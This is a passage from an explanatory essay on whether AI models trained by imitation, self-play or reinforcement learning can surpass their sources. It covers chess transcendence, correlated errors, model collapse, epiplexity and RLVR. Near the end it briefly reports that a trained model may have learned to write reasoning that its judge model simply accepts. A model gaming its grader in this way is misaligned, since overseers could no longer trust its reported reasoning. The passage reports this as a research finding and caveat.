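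Some of those statements will be false. If a fraction γ of the model's plausible new proposals are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 1/2, and one for every nine at γ = 1/10. These discoveries don't refute Zahavy, and they are modest because the researchers chose the question and the form of the answer. But wrong answers, such as most of those Hla received, are to be expected from a system that sometimes finds something new.

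The system then needs a way to tell the two apart. A chemist can try to make the compound. A model with a 1911 cutoff could test its equations against Mercury's orbit, as Einstein did in November 1915. Astronomers had by then known about the discrepancy in that orbit for over half a century.

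## A chess model that beat the players it learned from

A model can remove many errors without checking its answers if the people it learned from made different mistakes. Chess is a good test of this because ratings measure how well both the people and the model play.

A system that learns by copying an expert isn't generally meant to outperform that expert, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions under which such a system does. They define transcendence as a model outperforming the best of the group of experts it was trained to imitate.

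### Blindfold chess from lists of moves

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion public games played on the chess website Lichess from January to October 2023. They trained separate 50-million-parameter transformers, called ChessFormers, on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. The "experts" were therefore ordinary players, and many were weak.

Each model learned to predict the next character of a game record such as *1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6*. The records included the moves and the result, but no ratings. The models received neither the rules nor a view of the board, so they were in effect playing blindfold chess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

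The gap between two players' Lichess ratings predicts their results. Someone rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. To rate the models, the team used Stockfish, a very strong chess program that can be set to play at weaker levels. They had Stockfish at levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against versions of Maia, a program that imitates human players of particular strengths. This gave the three levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A player rated 1500 should score about 43, 12 and 2 points against them, so the models' ratings depend mostly on the games against level 1.

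At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. Elsewhere, the team puts the model capped at 1000 at around 1450. Even at that rating, it should score about 93% against the best players in its training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

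### Why copying is not enough, and why a vote can be

Suppose there are k experts, and expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward scores each move, and R(f) is the average reward that a player f earns over the test positions. Transcendence then means that

R(model) > the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. Zhang and colleagues consider an ideal model, with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, and assume that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model then learns the average of the experts:

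model(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

Average reward is linear in these probabilities, meaning that doubling a move's probability doubles its contribution. Under these assumptions, the reward of a model that only imitates the experts is the average of their rewards, so the model can't outperform the best expert. If three players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model finds it in 60%.

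Lowering the temperature changes this. If several players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time and spread the other 40% evenly over four mistakes, the model learns to give the best move a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.1. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 60% of the time, as the players do. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the best move's share to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the best move. This has the same effect as letting the players vote and choosing the most popular move.

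Suppose instead that 60% of the players' moves in that position are the same mistake, perhaps because most beginners fall for the same trap. The vote then picks the mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low temperature achieves transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely answer would do so. If the most likely answer is usually bad, lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

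The best move can win a combined vote without a majority. Suppose one player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes mistake A, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes mistake B. Each player's most frequent move is a mistake, but averaging the two gives the best move 40% and each mistake 30%, so the combined vote is always right. A model trained on a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one can also learn to leave out the random moves.

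### How far the chess result supports the theory

The theory assumes that every expert has faced every position, which isn't true of chess. After about the sixteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model has no votes to count and has to estimate what players would do based on similar positions.

The model seems to choose better moves at a lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against Stockfish at level 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of this gain came from a small number of positions, where it was sometimes over 5 points.

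That pattern makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder. The games lasted about 38 moves. A player with a 5% chance of a serious blunder on each move would get through only 14% of such games without one, compared with 68% for a player with a 1% chance.

Maia's developers had already seen a similar effect. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every version of Maia plays above the ratings of the people it learned from. Its developers compare playing Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out, though it still makes many human-like blunders. Zhang and colleagues added the proof and the comparison across temperatures.

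The team suggests that the model capped at 1500 failed because its data had too little variety. Extra random errors may explain most of the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't fully explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. To test this explanation, the team measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than a hundred times. As expected, variety was highest under the 1000 cap and lowest under the 1500 cap. But positions that common are mostly openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out much of the game.

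Later results make another possible explanation less likely, namely that a network this small, playing blindfold, can't get far beyond 1500 whatever its data. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a 210-million-parameter chess model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. In 200 games against the ChessFormer capped at 1500, it won 163 and lost 7, equivalent to a lead of 363 rating points. It led by only 166 points against Chess-GPT, which has 51 million parameters, like ChessFormer, and reads game records one character at a time. So a network of ChessFormer's size can play considerably better than ChessFormer did, although Chess-GPT may also have had more training.

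Badanin's work also shows how far real imitation can fall short of the ideal model in the theory. He fine-tuned a version of his model on games by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. It became better at predicting Nakamura's moves, but its rating fell from 1890 to 1850. At that rating it would score about 30% against the version of Stockfish Badanin used for testing, which was limited to 2000. A few thousand of a grandmaster's games evidently don't contain enough information for a network of this kind to learn how he chooses his moves.

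Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. This is evidence that reducing randomness helps outside chess, but not that the models transcended the people who wrote their training text, because the team did not compare the two.

### Three ways to outdo every source

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its best member. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested each in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who governs a certain place. Each simulated expert had a mix of true and false beliefs about this world and wrote short paragraphs based on them. The researchers fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs and had them complete true statements.

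Denoising, the voting effect from chess, requires experts who answer the same questions but make different mistakes. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts, but GPT-2 got over 80% right after training on the answers of a hundred such experts. On a typical fact, about twenty experts gave the right answer, while the other eighty were split among many wrong names. But at temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

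Selection requires experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 70%. If each wrote 80% of the texts on their own subject, a model that copies the mixture will get

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

on both subjects. It beats both experts even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that all experts were equally likely to have answered any given question. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that plain imitation can transcend only if the better expert on a question also tends to be the one who writes more about it.

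The team divided the facts into 5,000 areas. Each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in certain areas. An expert who was right about 10% of an area wrote down 10% of its facts at the strictest setting and 28% at the loosest setting tested. Accuracy was better at the stricter settings, and nearly perfect with enough experts. The experts' errors seem to have been random here too, so the experiment is weak evidence for Abreu and colleagues' claim that selection is the remedy when non-experts share a misconception.

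Cunningham (2023) had already pointed out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that selection works if the people who write most about a topic know most about it. It can fail for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may know least. When he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as facts, much as an astrologer would.

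A model can generalise by combining facts known to different experts. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won, but neither could say which award the film's writer received. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have known. They then tested it on combinations that no single expert could have known. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a method that always gives the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

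The score rose above 60% when the model could name the writer before giving the award. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

They also give a reason to expect generalisation when there are enough examples of combined facts. Memorising the examples requires storing each one, whereas looking up two facts in turn requires storing only the single facts, plus a fixed amount for the lookup method. If training favours the simplest adequate solution, the model will switch to lookup once the combined examples sufficiently outnumber the single facts. In the experiment, the model trained on 80,000 combined examples and about 54,500 single facts, yet it failed on two-thirds of the new combinations. Either the lookup method takes a lot of storage, or training favours simple solutions less strongly than they assume.

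Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model finds an ability that none of its sources had. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. ChessFormer mostly plays moves that weak players would often have chosen, but it plays them more consistently. At best, it plays better than every player in its data without adding new knowledge.

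Cunningham describes two further ways in which a model trained by imitation might outperform people. It could find patterns that people miss, for example by learning to predict records of the night sky better than any astronomer, though he had no clear example of a language model outperforming people this way. It could also use tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgments but can't state.

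### When professionals make the same mistake

Voting should remove many of the scattered errors professionals make, such as typing mistakes, arithmetic slips and overlooked clauses, but not the errors they share. If a tax rule changed last year, most documents in a corpus will state the old rule. A model that follows the majority will state it too, and lowering the temperature will only make it do so more consistently.

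There is some evidence from programming that language models copy human errors. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code before the faulty line in each of 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects, and asked them to continue it. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151). Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original programmer's mistake, as were 83% of GPT-4o's.

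This shows that models can reproduce human errors, but it doesn't show that most programmers would have made the same errors. A model may have memorised the old file. Guo and colleagues also judged each line without running it, by its similarity to the buggy and corrected versions. The models are now old.

Taking the most common answer from several models has a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes didn't show which one. Some agreement is likely by chance on multiple-choice questions, though much less than 87%. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the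 best one, which probably lowered its score.

Choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily make their errors more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

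Voting can work very well when models make different errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a group of models chose among twelve candidate answers to each problem. On the 2024 AIME competition mathematics problems, the group did as well as a perfect selector would have with the same candidates. Such problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that fail are less likely to agree by accident.

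Choosing among models' answers can't help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happened on 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics test, which limits any vote among those models to 94.8% accuracy. On a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions that could be checked, but the right answer still had to be picked out from the others.

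Training data can also be of little help when the work is too unusual. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model to copy the chess engine Stockfish rather than people, leaving out positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens. The model matched Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on ordinary positions, but only 30% of the time on positions with extra pieces of some type, although 97% of its moves there were still legal. The drop was much smaller on puzzles with only one good move at each step, where the model solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of unusual ones. Some of the larger drop may therefore reflect positions where several moves were about equally good. But in positions with up to fifteen white knights, the model matched Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

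Longer work creates another difficulty. A chess move takes only a few characters and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a business plan takes thousands of tokens and two good plans may have little in common. Choosing the most likely token at each step is not the same as choosing the plan most professionals would prefer, and the most common plan may not be the best one.

Political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* (Programmable Mutter) that the chess result shows a model extracting a group's collective knowledge, rather than becoming generally intelligent. He wonders whether this explains why AI assistants seem to help weaker employees more than strong ones. The chess models fit that pattern, because only those trained on weaker players surpassed their sources. But employees can reject or misunderstand an assistant's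 advice, which the chess experiment didn't test.

Beating the best individual may also be too easy a standard. Cunningham distinguishes it from a stricter one, beating whoever gives the best answer to each question. In the earlier example, the model scores 82% and the lawyer and the chemist each score 70%, but a firm that sends legal questions to the lawyer and chemistry questions to the chemist scores 90%.

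## Self-play and synthetic data: can computation add information?

The ChessFormers outplayed the players they were trained on by combining what many of those players knew. Some people think no program can do more than this, because anything it calculates from its training data must already be in the data. A theorem from information theory seems to support this view.

### The data processing inequality

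Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality applies when you compute Z from Y alone, without another look at X:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose a fair coin lands out of your sight, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin, out of a possible 1. If a clerk copies the report and gets 10% of copies wrong, the copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would carry 0.53 bits, and no clerk can do better without seeing the coin or finding another witness.

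The proof is short, as Li, Sun and Deng (2026) show in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. You can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "once you know". Once you know Y, Z adds no information about X, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). Adding random numbers to the computation doesn't help, because the clerk's coin flips are independent of yours.

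For a language model, X is a fact about the world, Y is the training data and Z is the trained weights. The inequality means the model can't learn facts that the data contains no information about. However long a model computes, it can't determine a client's bank balance from documents unrelated to the client.

But the inequality still allows a system to work out what follows from its data. In terms of mutual information, anyone who has the number 8633 already has its factors, 89 and 97, because they follow from it. A proved theorem likewise contains no more information than the axioms. Mutual information doesn't measure the work of deriving one from the other, which is most of what people pay mathematicians and accountants for.

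### Chess from the rules alone

AlphaZero, the program from Sutton's Go example, also learned chess without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The weights start out random, and training repeats this loop:

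1. The program searches ahead from the current position. It tries out continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often.
2. It turns the number of times the search tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked at what happens next.
3. It picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
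4. The rules determine the result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
6. The improved network guides the next search.

For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − sum of π × log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network predicted 0.5 and the player lost, the first term is 2.25. The second term is the cross-entropy that language models also minimise, with the search's choices in place of a human author's. So AlphaZero does learn by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player made from itself and a search.

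Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions in total, and used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours, AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may have held it back. But AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero had also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings.

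The knowledge in AlphaZero's weights came from the rules and a lot of computation. The rules determine who has won a finished game, so in principle they also determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by checking every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. AlphaZero's search checks a tiny share of the continuations, and training stores what the search finds in the network's weights. The learning probably starts with endings, where even a poor player's search can find a checkmate. Once the network recognises such positions, a search that starts a few moves earlier can stop when it reaches one.

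Self-play does not violate the data processing inequality. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, so by the theorem's measure there was no uncertainty about that move to reduce, and AlphaZero learned nothing.

AlphaZero's play went beyond anything in human data, but its designers had to use computation to produce that knowledge. The knowledge is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, and Silver's team trained a separate network for each game.

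### Measuring what a limited learner can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, blame the classical theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. They describe three paradoxes, each a statement that the theory supports and practice seems to contradict:

1. Deterministic computation can't create information. But AlphaZero started with rules that fit in a few hundred bytes and ended up with a network of tens of millions of parameters.
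2. The order of the data doesn't affect how much information it contains. But, as with 8633, predicting a product from its prime factors is easier than the reverse.
3. A model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced the data. But a reader who can predict the murderer's name in a mystery novel has solved the crime, while the author may simply have chosen a murderer and then planted the clues.

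Their alternative measure is epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, take the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data using it

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The second part is the data's time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to an observer with that much computing power.

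Suppose three programs can compress a file. The first is 10 bits long and leaves 1,000 bits to encode, the second is 200 bits long and leaves 500, and the third is 600 bits long and leaves 450. The totals are 1,010, 700 and 1,050 bits, so the second program is best. Its length, 200 bits, is the file's epiplexity, and the 500 bits it leaves are the file's time-bounded entropy.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve:

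epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the model first saw the token − loss of the final model)

This is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the loss averages 5 bits per token over the first million tokens, 4 over the second million and 3 from then on, the estimate is 2 million + 1 million = 3 million bits. On pure noise, the loss stays at 5, so the estimate is zero. On a simple repeating pattern, it might drop from 5 to 0 within a thousand tokens, so the estimate is at most 5,000 bits. This method is rough, and a more rigorous one that compares a student model with its teacher throughout training usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

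### Simple rules, complicated patterns

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits are enough to write it down. The team gave language models a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later, then measured the information in 100 million tokens of such results.

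| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly fell to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly fell | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data were almost identical and did the same amount of computation. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and rule 30 produces something a limited observer can't tell from noise. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and a model can learn how they behave without simulating every step. So computation can create learnable structure, but it can also create noise.

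In another experiment, the models could write out intermediate rows before giving the answer. This helped only above a certain threshold of computing power, where it suddenly worked better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. A learner without enough computing power to run the simulation may therefore need to learn more about the patterns than one that can run it.

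The team tested the third paradox by hiding up to five cells of the starting row from the models and asking for the result of four steps of rule 30. The models had to guess the hidden cells, which the program that made the data never had to do. They eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as you would expect if they were trying every combination (32 for five cells). This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting data can require abilities that producing it did not.

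### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee generalisation to any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to that task. They trained some models on chess games with the moves before the final board, and others on the same games with the board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles.

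*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes two of the same researchers, describes the link with generalisation as "largely untested". The team trained a small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven tests. With only five data points, this is suggestive at best. They then used epiplexity to choose training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.3% on average, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% for no selection. Even if epiplexity is a good guide to useful data, the practical gains so far are small.

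### Models trained on their own output

Synthetic data is training data produced by a program. If self-play can turn a few rules into superhuman chess, perhaps a language model could improve by training on textbooks it wrote. The best-known evidence against this is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the one before.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) explains that rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If so, a successor trained only on those sentences will never mention it, and neither will any later generation. The paper also proves that if you repeatedly fit a bell curve to a fixed number of samples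 from the previous curve, its spread eventually shrinks to zero. Imperfect training and limits on what a network can represent add further errors.

They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next generation of the model on those continuations. Performance got worse over the generations. By the fifth, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than a hundred languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

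The experiment was harsher than necessary because the team generated text using beam search. This method looks for highly probable continuations, so unusual text was already scarce before the next generation started training. Low temperatures have a similar effect. They made the ChessFormers stronger players, but Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models deteriorated faster when trained on text sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

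Their main objection was that Shumailov's team threw away most or all of the old data at each step, whereas new text on the web is added to what is already there. They pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, then trained new models on stories written by earlier ones. When the new stories replaced the old, the error rose with each generation. When the team kept everything, it stayed level or fell. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it, so the original stories mattered and not just the quantity of text. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "real" stories, so what mattered was keeping a fixed source, whether or not people wrote it.)

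They also analysed a simple linear model in which each generation adds some error. If new data replace the old, the added errors are 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which comes to 100 after a hundred generations. If the data accumulate, the added errors are at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65. If each generation trains on a larger set of purely synthetic data, they are roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is about 5.2 after a hundred generations and keeps growing.

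But a model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded over the generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting it as collapse if the error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still reported both that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that enough real data keeps training stable.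 Theorists are still working out how much real data is enough. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a new paper on the bell-curve case, whose title describes collapse as avoidable "even as real data vanishes".

AI-written text can also bring new information to the web. *ai cannibalism* points out that people give models new text and private documents, and some of that ends up in what the models write. For example, an AI-written report based on a company's sales figures may contain facts that appear nowhere else online.

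### What a checker adds

Keeping the real data stops a model from losing information, but the data processing inequality still sets the limit at what those data contain. Going beyond it requires another source. If S is a signal from outside, such as the result of running a program, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;S|Y)

The extra term is the information about X that the signal provides and the data did not. It is usually small. A test provides at most one bit per attempt when half of a model's attempts pass, and about 0.08 bits when 1% pass, but a developer can run a test millions of times.

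A verifier can help in two ways. A laboratory measurement provides a fact about the world that wasn't in the data. A proof checker or the rules of chess may provide no new information in the classical sense, since the rules could already be in the training data and everything else follows from them. They still help because the model has too little computing power to work out all the consequences. AlphaZero improved in this second way, and the classical formula doesn't measure that gain.

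A model can also produce good answers without being able to recognise them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. With one attempt per problem, it was within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. When it generated fifty candidates per problem, the best one was that close on 60.4%, but the one it chose using its own probabilities was that close on only 19.2%. Training a new model on all the answers would teach it mostly mistakes, whereas a checker can pick out the good ones.

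The checker doesn't have to be perfect. For an idealised task with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if the share of wrong labels is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the checker keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With no checker, both are 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the checker keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, it rises to 75%. When 70% of the labels are wrong, for instance, the checker keeps 27 correct examples and 21 wrong ones out of every hundred, so the correct ones are in the majority. Above the threshold the wrong ones win, and the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

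A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries for use as training data, selecting among them with Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting with Llama 2 itself. This counts against the claim by Li and colleagues that synthetic data helps only when an outside signal shapes it. Another experiment by Su and colleagues also counts against it. They rewarded a generator for producing text with high epiplexity, without using a verifier, and a model trained on that text improved on a standard set of language tests. Neither result contradicts the inequality, because a model can get better at using the information it already has without gaining any facts about the world.

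Without a fixed standard, though, a model's judgment can drift. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to assess whether replies met users' requirements, which it had to infer. They then trained each new version on the previous version's verdicts. The judge's criticisms looked reasonable in every round, but it became stricter each time until it rejected nearly all the replies, even though the replies had not changed.

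## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: what they add to a trained model

The judge model in that experiment drifted because each version was trained on the verdicts of the one before. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this because the verifier stays the same. RLVR is one of the main methods for training models to reason at length before they answer. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve more often those it could already sometimes solve.

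### How the training works

A common form of RLVR, called GRPO, repeats this loop:

1. Take a problem with a checkable answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions, typically eight or sixteen.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its final answer, and 0 if not.
4. Calculate each solution's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group.
5. Adjust the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

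The advantage is

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The verifier checks only the final answer, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in an accepted solution.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often with problems slightly too hard for the model. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. If training returns to the problem twenty times and the chance stays at 1%,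 there is an 80% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, every attempt will almost certainly fail.

A developer can get some training signal from failures by giving every wrong answer a fixed penalty. This makes those mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead. Training on easier problems may also enable the model to solve a harder one.

### Better with one attempt, worse with hundreds

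*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 821 competition mathematics problems changed as training continued.

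| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The team also compared which of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, each model solved. The base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason.

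The arithmetic of pass@k explains how both columns can be right. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a

1 − 0.99^256 = 92%

chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 50%, pass@1 gains 49 points on that problem, but pass@256 can gain only 8. If training lowers the 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 loses less than a point, while pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

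*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) finds support for Yue's view in the model's weights. You can split the change that training makes to a weight matrix into simple components. When Ye, Dang and colleagues kept only the largest component and discarded the rest every ten steps, the model did almost as well on test problems. They take this as a sign that RLVR mostly adjusts which solutions a model tends to write. But this evidence is weak, because a simple change to the weights could also produce a new ability.

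### Was the base model guessing?

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue's team therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of unit tests.

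Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be right, as in Yue's tests, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. In competitive programming, two other trained models kept their lead over the model they started from.

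An AI model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, because checking so many solutions by hand would have cost too much. The researchers checked some of its rejections and agreed with them. They acknowledge that the trained model may partly have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

They also prove that rewarding right answers can improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the unsound ones. Then 90% of the solutions that training reinforces are sound, and the other 10% reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Even on practice questions that the trained model almost always answered correctly, typically only about 70% of its right answers had correct reasoning.

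### Longer training, and training on harder problems

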